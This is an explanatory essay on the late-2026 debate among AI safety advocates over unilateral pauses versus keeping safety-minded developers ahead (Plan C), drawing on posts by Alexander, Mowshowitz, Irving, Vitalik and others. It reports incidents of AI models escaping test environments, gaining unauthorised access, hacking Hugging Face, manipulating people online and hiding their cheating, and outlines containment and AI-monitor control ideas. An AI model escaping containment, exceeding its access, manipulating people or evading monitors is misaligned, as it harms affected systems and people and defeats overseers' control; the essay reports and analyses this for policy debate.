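# The AI Safety Strategy Debate After the 2026 US Midterms

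## The November 2026 debate and how it arose

In the autumn of 2026, people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI argued publicly about how to do it. Some want the companies that build the most capable AI to stop making it more capable, starting with any company that can be persuaded. Others want the most careful company to stay ahead, because they think less careful companies would take the lead if it stopped.

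On 10 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on risks from AI, covered the dispute in its fortnightly *AI Safety Newsletter*, under the subtitle "AI safety advocates clash over strategy". In the introduction to *AISN #85*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe two approaches. One is to convince AI developers to stop advancing capabilities. The other is to ensure that the lead belongs to the developers "considered the most responsible". They do not say in that sentence who makes this judgement, and much of the dispute is about it, because the company people usually have in mind is Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic is also one of the funders of Public First, a network that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules.

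Eight days after that issue, the center that publishes the newsletter led the MisAnthropic Statement, an open criticism of Anthropic's risk-taking released the day before the company first sold shares to the public. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. The center's position is a reason to check the newsletter's two-way framing against what the disputants themselves wrote, though it doesn't make the framing wrong. The disputants divide less neatly than the newsletter's introduction suggests.

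### Capabilities, alignment and the cost of restraint

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as write software, prove a theorem or find a security flaw in a bank's code. Alignment means making the model's goals and behaviour match what people intend, so that a model able to find the flaw reports it to the bank instead of using it to break in. A developer can make fast progress on capabilities and little on alignment. It can also, in principle, halt work on capabilities and continue work on alignment, which is what a call for a "pause" usually means.

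The fear of losing control of AI starts from how developers build it. They train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well with human raters or automatic checks, rather than writing its goals down as rules. A model that scores well may have the aims its developers wanted, or training may have produced some other aim that good scores happened to serve. The difference may never show while the system is weak or people are checking its work. If the system later becomes better than its overseers at planning and acting, they may discover the difference too late to correct it.

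People in the debate disagree about how near that point is. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes two schools of thought in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). The first expects AI to keep improving without yet replacing everything that humans do, a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The second thinks that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may be less than three years from having the power to destroy the world. It also expects that, even without a takeover, AI will soon bring dangers to computer security, physical security, politics and biosecurity that society needs much more time to prepare for. Vitalik says he has at most medium confidence in any of his own views on the matter.

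In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) sees no realistic path to human extinction from AI for at least three years. He describes how it might eventually happen if an AI behaved like a cancer, evading the other AI agents that monitor it for long enough to do great damage with biological weapons or convince governments that they are under nuclear attack. He accepts that the risk exists but rejects the idea that any sufficiently powerful AI is inherently dangerous.

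Decker also argues that competition makes it hard for one company to hold back alone. A developer can lower the risk by spending more on monitoring during training or by delaying whenever something looks dangerous, but its rivals may not spend the same time or money. It can sustain these measures only if it has some market power and a lead, meaning the time by which it is ahead of the next developer in capabilities. As a hypothetical example, if a careful company is three months ahead of a careless one and stops for three months while the other continues, the two are level when it starts again. If it stops for good, the careless company stays ahead from then on. Decker concludes that a pause by today's leaders would let the trailing companies catch up and leave everyone taking bigger risks.

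The arithmetic is correct if rivals' behaviour stays fixed. But a company that stops and explains why might persuade a government or another company to stop too. And a company that presses ahead to keep its three-month lead brings dangerous systems closer for everyone, including itself. Much of the November debate was about how large these two effects are.

### How the dispute unfolded

The sequence ran from early September to early December 2026.

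- **9 September.** Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. The post went viral, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, reported that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, helped along by chief executives of frontier developers who themselves called for a slowdown.
- **8 October.** Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier developers.
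- **About 31 October.** Scott Alexander, the author of the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, posted "Against SURA" on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place.
- **2 November.** Two newsletter writers responded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defended people who call on developers to stop. Decker took Alexander's side, in a post sponsored by Mechanize, a company that was using it to advertise for software engineers; he promised readers that his views were independent of the sponsor.
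- **3 November.** The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving published a third reply. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argued that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. Americans voted the same day.
- **10 November.** The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the clash.
- **28 November to 3 December.** Vitalik opened a second round on 28 November with a long criticism of Alexander, whom he counts among his heroes. A day later a pseudonymous LessWrong author went after the company at the centre of the argument: CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, set out the best case for what Anthropic seems to be doing and then a longer case against it. Alexander answered Vitalik on X, and on 3 December Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, answered Alexander.

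The election took place during this debate. Alexander's post and the first replies to it were public before vote counting began. Democrats won both the House and the Senate, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Associated Press figures cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). President Trump keeps his veto over federal legislation (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

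AI did not clearly decide the vote, either. Hiscott and Hendrycks call the results a success for advocates of AI regulation, but think it is unclear how strongly AI affected the races for Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) denies that this was "the AI election" but expects the new Congress to make strong AI legislation much more likely. That prospect matters to the strategy debate because a government-imposed pause is worth more effort if governments might actually impose one. But the people arguing on 2 November did not yet know the result.

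### SURA, Plan A and Plan C

Alexander's post introduced three labels that are used throughout the exchange. He used them to argue against one of the positions they describe, so they need to be defined carefully.

SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is Alexander's name for a family of ideas, and its supposed holders did not choose it. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander divides it into three claims about actors who are "alignment-pilled", slang for convinced that alignment is a serious problem. The first is that an alignment-pilled company must stop on its own, whether or not it expects the race to continue without it. The second is that the company's alignment-pilled employees should quit, even if they work on alignment and even if they think their employer is morally better than its competitors. The third is that an alignment-pilled country should ban or heavily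 restrict AI progress by itself, whatever it expects other countries to do. Alexander's hypothetical example is a future United States that does this while China races on.

The definition is contentious because Alexander says, before listing the planks, that SURA comes "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Few people would describe their own strategy that way, and his critics do not. Mowshowitz's restatement keeps the demand that companies stop and employees quit "even without reciprocity" but omits the clause about having no plan. Vitalik reduces the position to advice for an individual who works at a frontier developer and believes it is recklessly building something that could end the world. He says that person should leave, then explain their concerns to the press and to governments. Someone could follow that advice and still have a detailed view of what should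 happen next.

Irving objects most directly. He defends a unilateral pause, in which one company stops advancing capabilities without waiting for others. In his version, the company moves its staff to alignment and product work rather than dismissing them, and it resumes training if others do not pause in response. Irving thinks Alexander's conclusions do not hold for this version, and says Alexander concedes deep in his post that he is arguing against a weaker one.

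It therefore seems best to reserve the term SURA for the unconditional demand to stop, and stay stopped, even if you are sure your rivals will not. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander believes there is now a consensus for SURA among rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that have worried about AI for longer than most. LessWrong readers voted Irving's post up to 438 points, which suggests a lot of sympathy there for some kind of unilateral pause, but the post proposed a conditional pause rather than SURA.

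Alexander uses "Plan A" to mean working for a global pause in AI development. The label comes from *AI 2040*, a set of plans whose Plan A the Center for AI Safety had covered in July, but Alexander's category is broader and includes several of that document's plans. The work includes raising public awareness, educating politicians, and developing verification technology, which would let one country or company check that another is keeping to a pause.

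Plan C is the fallback if no global pause comes. Mowshowitz takes it to include every plan that does not involve working for a global pause, which would explain why nobody in the exchange talks about a Plan B. The term usually has a narrower meaning in the debate. As Vitalik describes it, developers who take alignment seriously race and widen their lead over those who do not. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to a pause among themselves, if there is more than one of them. They then put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible, and release it just before the others catch up.

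This is an opponent's summary, but Alexander does not dispute the sequence in the reply that Pace quotes. He confirms that he wants the most safety-minded companies to work out a pause among themselves, and he accepts Vitalik's point that they might fail. He resists the suggestion that he would like Plan C to happen.

No company has adopted Plan C as a document either. The closest description of a company following it comes from CA23, who infers from Anthropic's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. In CA23's account, Anthropic would then let AI-driven progress continue and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive action that would end the danger from everyone else's AI. That last step goes well beyond the careful release in Vitalik's summary, and a person could support Plan C while rejecting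 the pivotal act.

### The quarrel over what to do without a global pause

Alexander and his main critic, Mowshowitz, both say they would prefer a global pause. In his reply to Vitalik, Alexander insists that his first choice is a mutual pause agreed to by everyone, including governments, and that his second is a pause among the safety-minded companies. Mowshowitz writes that Alexander "clearly continues to support advocacy for a global pause". He agrees with Alexander that Plan A is the best option but probably will not happen, and that many of the futures that turn out well involve Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point, and thinks the practical differences between them are smaller than they first appear.

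Not everyone in the debate starts from that position. Decker supports Alexander's conclusion but thinks the danger is some years off, and he dismisses gambling everything on stopping AI through politics. Vitalik is uncomfortable with Plan C but sympathises with laboratories, in China and elsewhere, that publicly release their models' weights, which many supporters of a pause consider hazardous.

No global pause exists. According to headlines in the center's newsletter, the US and China had begun a dialogue on AI by late September, and six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House by mid-October, but neither headline announced a halt. The debate is therefore about what a careful company, an employee of one, or a single country should do in the meantime, and whether work towards Plan A hurts the chances of Plan C. Alexander thinks SURA would wreck Plan C without helping Plan A.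 Mowshowitz expects that reasonable calls to stop would help both, though he is unsure whether they would help or hurt Plan C.

The disagreement is partly about consequences, which evidence could in principle settle, and partly about whether building the technology is wrong whatever the consequences. On the moral question, the participants only exchanged analogies in the second round. Alexander compared a unilateral stop to a country scrapping its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace asked his readers to imagine working at an AI safety company that decides to build a doomsday device, on the grounds that its people are more upstanding than those at the company already building one.

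## The case for stopping now

Mowshowitz opens his reply to Alexander by arguing that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should perhaps stop, and ideally tell everyone else to stop too. He treats stopping as the default, so anyone who wants to continue needs a very good reason. The usual one is that somebody worse would build it instead.

Jacob Coxon heard that reason at work and rejected it. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September, California time, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that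 some who choose their words to sound sensible in the press admit in private that they are afraid.

Coxon said many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake. He said people at Anthropic have, but are locked in a race to get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. That reasoning, which he watched from the inside, is close to the reasoning behind Plan C. He calls it a hubristic gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's office chat. He thinks trying to solve alignment at top speed would require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists.

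### Who asks for what

The case for stopping contains separate demands on companies, employees and countries, and a person can accept one without the others.

Mowshowitz defends the demand that companies stop even if their rivals promise nothing in return. Irving does too, provided that a company resumes training if its pause influences nobody. Coxon doesn't go that far, but he is hopeful about agreements between US developers to slow down together, and says that preventing a global race may require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving capabilities.

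The clearest call for employees to quit came a month later in Bengio's (2026) *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which addressed the researchers he had taught and those who had learned from his work. He described how he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and asked them to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink.

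Coxon's appeal to his former colleagues was looser. He asked whether they should put their heads down or use the moment to "call for different conditions", which they could do without leaving their jobs. Ishual and Bagiński (2025) had made a similar request a year earlier in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. They argued that many people who join AI companies to make them safer would privately prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in all areas), and that these people should say so publicly.

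Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, comes closest to championing the demand that a country act alone. The day after Coxon's posts, he promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Such a law could bind American companies whatever China did, but Sanders had only promised a bill at that point, and its terms might make US restraint depend on other countries. Most of the scientists who want governments to act ask for international measures. In October, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, joined 400 scientists calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

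In defining SURA, Alexander combines all three demands, makes them unconditional, and adds that the people who make them have no plan if the race continues. This is a recognisable description of a coalition, but it fits the individuals less well. Bengio, for instance, doubts that governments will regulate in time, and wants the people who leave to help build a different kind of AI.

### Can anyone solve alignment at this speed?

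Two Anthropic employees gave the pessimists some of their best evidence when they replied publicly to Coxon while still working at the company. Nolan (2026) reported their replies in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years. He said that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and that it isn't clear one is on the way. Samuel Marks, who heads the Cognitive Oversight team, said, speaking for himself, that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can nudge them towards better behaviour.

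The argument builds on that admission. Developers cannot reliably align the models they already have, yet they are racing to build AI that improves itself. Benton (2026) warns in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that if they succeed, progress may go from fast to uncontrollable. Any company that spends longer on safety loses ground to its competitors, so people will have the least time to work on the problem when it is hardest. Even a careful company that builds self-improving AI first may well fail to align it, and if it would probably fail, it gives up little by stopping.

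Some of this had already happened. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Benton describes hundreds of OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic models manipulating people on the internet. He thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. These incidents show that two leading developers failed to contain models much less powerful than the ones people fear most, but they are weaker evidence about whether anyone can align those more powerful models.

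Both companies hope that more powerful models will work out how to make future AI safe, and their executives have said that more capable models mostly follow users' intentions better. If they are right, a pause on capabilities would also delay some of the tools for alignment. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had just argued that safer AI requires more powerful AI, also called racing towards self-improving AI risky. He favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

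Some made-up numbers show how much the case for stopping depends on pessimism about alignment. Suppose a careful company's superintelligence would end in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time and a careless rival's 85 per cent. If the careful company stops, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone else stops too, in which case the risk falls to 5 per cent. Otherwise the rival builds it. The overall risk after stopping is then 77 per cent, slightly lower than 80. Now suppose alignment is easier, and the careful company would fail 10 per cent of the time and the rival 30 per cent. With the other numbers unchanged, stopping raises the risk from 10 per cent to 27.5. A unilateral stop would then reduce the risk only if the chance that everyone else will stop too were above 80 per cent.

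The argument for stopping now depends on the claim that a careful company would be nearly as dangerous as a careless one, and Hubinger's estimate doesn't establish that. He gave a minimum, and it was for AI as a whole rather than for one company's system. A 2022 survey that Nolan cites found that the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Those figures are alarming, but they don't compare careful companies with careless ones either.

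Mowshowitz doesn't claim to know either. He respects the people who think alignment under Plan C is close to hopeless and says they have good arguments, but he is not fully convinced. He thinks alignment could be difficult but very doable, and that superintelligence could go badly even if alignment is solved. He also says other arguments for stopping would remain even if all the ones Alexander lists were false.

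### Is it wrong to take part?

A person who can't judge those odds may still think that nobody has the right to take them. Deontologists believe that some acts, such as killing innocent people, are wrong whatever good they might do. On this view, it is also wrong to impose a serious risk of death on everyone alive, even if a rival is willing to do it. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist, but he agrees that building something that dangerous looks wrong by that standard.

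Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers a kind of answer to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He recalls asking himself, years before he founded the company, whether to work on AI at all, and deciding that it was a mistake to think of AI as having a fixed probability of disaster. People can change the size of the risk by how they train, test and govern the technology, so they have to ask how to build it as well as whether to. This is a fair objection to treating the risk as a constant, but it is less reassuring given that Anthropic's own head of alignment science does not think the company has a plan.

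Vitalik makes a different moral argument, about rules that rivals can share. He compares an openly domineering post by Suhail, a US tech entrepreneur, with a careful, regretful passage by Alexander on Plan C. Vitalik thinks both argue that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good guys, and that we should therefore build it before the bad guys do. He tests this against the principle that we should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, which he associates with the Golden Rule, Kant, and Alexander's own essays from the 2010s.

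The argument "We are the good guys, so we must win" fails that test because any competitor can make it just as sincerely, and Bengio thinks competitors already have. He says each American company believes it must reach self-improving AI first because only it will deploy the technology morally, and that people make a similar argument for the United States against China. If they all act on it, they all speed up, and each one's progress confirms the others' fears.

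Vitalik also borrows an idea from Alexander's essay "Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons". A fair debate is an asymmetric weapon because it helps whoever has the better case, while violence is symmetric because it works equally well for either side. Racing also looks symmetric, since extra chips and longer training runs help a reckless company as much as a cautious one. Vitalik adds that in a typical conflict the other side has about as much reason as you do to think it is right. Someone who imposes their own idea of justice in that situation can be hard to tell from someone who is merely selfish.

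The test leaves out people who won't follow the rule, though. If every developer adopted "stop when you think the technology could end the world" and agreed about the danger, there would be no race, but the rule binds only those who do both. Alexander's reply, which Pace quotes, starts from this problem. He supports bargains that leave everyone better off, but if people try their hardest to strike one and fail, he does not think the next step is to press the better side to surrender.

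He offered three comparisons besides unilateral nuclear disarmament. He dislikes both American parties but votes Democratic as the lesser of two evils, and would not tell good citizens to give up voting or donating. He thinks war is evil but would not ask Ukrainians to desert their army. He hates Twitter but stays on it because the bad people would otherwise have it to themselves. He admits none of these comparisons is perfect.

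In Pace's counterexamples, the better side does the same dangerous thing as its rival. In one, you are the government of Mexico. Drug cartels are arming to overthrow you, and a second militia is arming to overthrow you first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill all crops and everyone, and one country stockpiles them to threaten you before its rival can. In a third, people found a lethally addictive social network to beat an existing one, and promise to make it safe once everyone has joined. Pace asks whether you should reward the better side in each case or condemn it along with its rival.

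The two sets of analogies differ on whether the better side's effort helps cause the harm it is meant to prevent. A Ukrainian soldier's rifle doesn't endanger Ukrainians the way a Russian missile does, and a vote for Democrats doesn't help Republicans win. In Pace's stories, the second group's project is itself a source of the catastrophe. Those stories seem closer to the truth if the careful company can't control what it builds, but if it can, the army is the better comparison. So the moral dispute depends a good deal on the technical one about alignment.

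But Pace's first two stories also make you a government that has just foiled the worse group and can now choose to punish the other. Nobody in the AI race seems to have that power, and Alexander is asking what to do when no such government has acted. Pace's last example, about an employee whose safety company turns to building a doomsday device, avoids this problem because the employee can't stop either company and only has to decide whether to stay and help.

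### Using up everyone's time

Mowshowitz also holds that advancing capabilities leaves everyone less time before dangerous systems arrive. When the leading company reaches a new level, its competitors learn that it is possible, and investors fund their efforts to match it. The competitors may also train their own models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. The leader then has to advance again to stay ahead. Governments and alignment researchers work more slowly, and this race leaves them less time even if they had no say in it.

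The time saved by a unilateral stop depends on how much the leader's rivals rely on following it. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and stops for good. If its rivals continue at the same speed, they reach each new level three months later than the leader would have, so the world gains three months in total. It gains more only if the rivals also slow down because they had been copying the leader or using its results to raise money. Decker thinks the trailing companies would just catch up. The argument depends heavily on the copying effect, which nobody in the exchange has measured.

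The leading company itself supports the premise that safety work needs more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He concludes that they should pace themselves rather than stop. Benton thinks that even holding progress at today's rate, instead of the much faster rate the companies want, could be a win. He says the technical machinery for that can exist, and that the obstacles are a lack of political will and the risk that an agreement among companies to restrain themselves would break antitrust law.

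### What the resignations changed

Mowshowitz writes in a heading of his reply that quitting a major AI company while raising the alarm "obviously works". Coxon's case is the best test of this claim because so much happened in the weeks that followed.

Coxon's resignation clearly drew attention to AI safety. The Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September they had 169 million views, which paddo (2026) calculated in *I Agree With Jacob* was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI. *Time* ran a story on the industry's alarm, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), and its summary credited the resignation with putting AI safety in the spotlight.

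Coxon also prompted other insiders to talk. Hubinger and Marks responded to him directly. Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier and planned to explain why at some point, but he writes that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now. These are the best-supported causal links in the story because they come from the people involved.

Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns when he promised his bill, so the resignation plausibly affected when he spoke. But he had already called for safeguards and regulation, and might have proposed something similar without the resignation.

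It is harder to say what moved the chief executives. That same week Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and over the weekend he published his call for a slower pace. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Coxon may have prompted Amodei to publish sooner, but support for slowing down predated Coxon's post. Amodei says he became convinced over the last few months, and the first of his two reasons is how fast AI had advanced since roughly the summer. Pachocki's post in favour of slowing down appeared two days before Coxon's, and in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

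Governments seem to have reacted mainly to the models' behaviour. The UN Security Council called Bengio in September to brief it on the recent AI incidents, and Bengio's speech opens with agents that escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and hid their cheating. Nichols likewise links the scientists' October letter to several high-profile cybersecurity incidents. Neither the briefing nor the letter should be counted as a result of the resignations. Opinion polls from that autumn can't separate the effect of the incidents from that of the resignations, because the public learned of them so close together.

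Benton's departure is a weaker test. He wants the public to demand that AI companies disclose more about how fast their models are improving, report safety incidents and near misses under stricter rules, and let outsiders check that they meet their own safety standards. These demands are addressed to the whole industry, and he names no step that Anthropic took because he left. Coxon posted within about two weeks of Benton's departure, so it would be very hard to separate their effects on opinion.

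Coxon's resignation partly prompted Bengio's October letter to researchers. Bengio quotes Coxon telling *Time* that colleagues had accepted the race and decided that the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. The scientists' call for an international regulator came five days after the letter, but their campaign had 400 signatories and was presumably under way before the letter appeared.

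So the evidence supports a narrower claim than Mowshowitz's heading. A resignation can draw enormous attention to a danger and get people inside the companies to describe it openly. It is much less clear whether resignations change policy, and none of these departures stopped a frontier developer. On the day Coxon posted, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Amodei responded by proposing to regulate the industry's speed, and Karpf objects that the company currently winning the race should not be the one to set that speed.

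### If the cautious leave

Coxon's warning also owed some of its force to colleagues who had not resigned. Nolan points out that dramatic departures from AI companies are fairly common. This one differed in its target, and also because two senior people still at Anthropic confirmed parts of the warning. If everyone who shared their worries had left a year earlier, nobody at the company could have confirmed it.

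One problem with demanding that employees quit is that those who worry about the risk are more likely to leave, so the companies would keep the staff who worry least. Benton says his former colleagues feel torn between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place, and continuing, which would risk taking part in enormous harm. Bengio admits there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public doesn't have.

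He replies that this access achieves too little, because safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, the loss of a safety researcher does the world less harm than it seems. Researchers who leave could join LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal last year to try to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work. Benton is joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. He argues that governments won't find the will to restrain capabilities while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier.

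These answers work better for some jobs than for others. An evaluator at METR can check a company's claims without worrying about its share price, but someone has to monitor a training run while it happens, and that person needs to be inside the company. The objection hardly applies to people in Coxon's line of work, since a pretraining researcher who leaves is no longer making models more capable. Alexander's version of SURA would have alignment staff quit along with everyone else. This is the least convincing part of the position, and it does not appear in Coxon's thread or Benton's essay.

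The other difficulty is that few people quit at once. More than 1,300 employees signed the July letter, but only a handful of departures over safety drew wide notice in the following months. A company can replace a handful of people but could not easily replace several hundred researchers who left in the same week. Each of those researchers would have to trust the rest to follow, and the first to go would lose their jobs and influence whether or not anyone did. Bengio tells a similar story about nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, but within a year the plan had failed because neither side would leave the arms race first. He tells the story to encourage people to step out of such races, though it also shows how rarely anyone does.

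Ishual and Bagiński avoid most of this by asking employees to speak out rather than quit. An employee who stays and publicly backs a ban keeps their access, and the company still has a cautious person on staff. Employees who want to spend less political capital could present themselves as willing to cooperate if enough others do, and determined to win if they don't. But speaking out puts less pressure on the employer than quitting, because the employee keeps working there.

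Mowshowitz defends quitting by considering the effect of one more person leaving. He grants that Plan C matters and that SURA would damage it if everyone the slogan addresses obeyed, because no careful company would be left to hold the lead. But a few more people leaving loudly is a much smaller change, and he says it isn't obvious whether that would help or hurt Plan C. He expects reasonable calls to stop to help on balance, though extreme ones could do harm. He also agrees that the world as a whole should work for a global pause while preparing for its failure, but doesn't think this means every person or group has to do both.

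That seems right about consequences, and it answers the worry that each resignation makes the companies less cautious. But it fits poorly with the moral argument. If taking part is wrong whatever rivals do, it is wrong for every employee, and they should all leave. If they all did, the result would be the extreme version of stopping that Mowshowitz concedes could hurt Plan C. A deontologist can accept that result, but someone who supports resignations because they raise the odds of survival has to care how many people leave, which jobs they held and what they do next.

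## The case for keeping safety-minded developers ahead

Alexander prefers a global pause (Plan A) but opposes telling careful companies to stop on their own. According to Mowshowitz's summary of "Against SURA", Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail, so many of the futures that go well depend on someone making the fallback, Plan C, work. A strategy that slightly improves the odds of Plan A but ruins Plan C could therefore leave everyone worse off.

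Public campaigning and verification technology mostly serve Plan A. Plan C needs the people who run AI companies to take alignment seriously, because they will decide how to spend the lead. Most of this work is compatible, and Mowshowitz thinks all of it helps both plans to some degree. Alexander thinks SURA is different because it takes safety-minded developers, which Plan C needs most, out of the race. The companies most likely to heed a moral appeal to stop are the ones that already worry about alignment. If two of five frontier developers took the danger seriously, a campaign that persuaded every company open to persuasion would remove those two and leave the other three racing.

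Alexander also argues that SURA makes a global pause less likely. One possible reason is that a company that has already stopped can't offer to stop in exchange for concessions from its rivals. Another comes from *We're Not Ready*, an earlier essay on pausing. It holds that the world is far from ready even for early versions of AI that could cause a catastrophe, but warns that campaigning for a pause might produce only a partial one. After a ban in one country, for example, pause advocates might lose much of their political support while the most reckless developers carried on elsewhere.

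Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of the main arguments for stopping: the hopelessness of alignment, the evil of racing, lost time and the power of resignations. He prefers what he regards as the traditional strategy of supporting Plan A while preparing for Plan C.

### Where the plan letters come from

Alexander took his letters from *AI 2040*, a scenario published on 9 July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, which predicted that the race would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario is a recommendation, and in announcing it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called it the least bad plan they knew of. They think it is plausible enough to aim for, but they don't predict that it will happen.

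In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each side can inspect. Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group estimates the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. He says the monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready. Both countries then raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most brilliant humans and put those systems to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. "Global pause" describes only part of this Plan A, because the plan also includes a good deal of AI progress.

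The AI Futures Project contrasts its plan with four others, B, C, D and S, which cover the main ways the US might respond, or fail to respond, to superintelligence. One version of Plan S would dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. Alexander's two broader categories lose some of this detail, because a plan that relies on the US government and one that relies on a single company would both count as Plan C if neither aims at a global pause.

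Alexander's stated preference for a global pause looks sincere. He wrote some of *AI 2040*, though less than he had of *AI 2027*, and he and the group decided not to list him as an author, partly so that he could discuss it more freely. He wrote that he had been in something like despair about AI for a year or two, and that Plan A felt like the best hope of doing something actually good. He has also recommended grants to organisations building the monitoring technology.

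The scenario is much less favorable to his fallback. It argues that the winner of the race probably won't have much of a lead, or slow down unilaterally to reduce the risk. Its best guess is that the heads of the big AI companies understand the danger and carry on anyway, perhaps because each sees himself as the lesser evil. It agrees that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but doesn't advocate this strategy because it judges the chance of extinction or a global dictatorship to be frighteningly high.

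Plan A and Plan C also conflict over secrecy. *AI 2040* has governments make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Plan C requires careful companies to keep careless ones behind, so the careful companies would have to guard their research closely until a global deal obliged them to publish it.

### Plan C step by step

The plan begins with safety-minded companies racing to widen their lead. The relevant lead is the gap between the last company willing to join a pause and the first one that isn't. Suppose a careful company is one month ahead of a second careful company and four months ahead of a careless one. If both careful companies stop when the first reaches a dangerous level, they have four months before the careless one catches up. If the second refuses to stop, the first has only one month. Adding a company to the pause can therefore gain more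 time than training faster. In practice, CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month.

Under this strategy, the careful companies agree to a shared pause just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, so they have to recognise that moment when it comes. If they stop too early, they use up their lead studying models that may not yet have the worst problems, and if they stop too late, they may already have lost control. Irving points out that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence that depends on guessing what others will do. He is writing about conditional pauses, but rivals would need to make the same kind of judgement to pause together just before superintelligence.

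The best sign that they might manage it came in September. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that Amodei published his call for a slower pace on a Saturday morning, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. But agreeing in principle commits a company to very little. And if everyone who agreed that weekend counts as safety-minded, there are hardly any careless American companies for Plan C to keep them ahead of.

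During the pause, the companies put all their effort into making one AI system safe. Alexander's account of Plan A suggests what that might involve. Developers keep the AI in a data centre it can't escape, set other AIs to monitor it, and deliberately create misaligned models to study. As they trust the system more, they use it for more of the alignment research. Under Plan A, this work goes on for years and the monitoring AIs come from other companies and countries, whereas under Plan C, one or two companies might have four months. Thousands of AI researchers working in parallel could do a great deal in that time, but only if the people in charge can tell good alignment research from bad, and they would have very little time to check.

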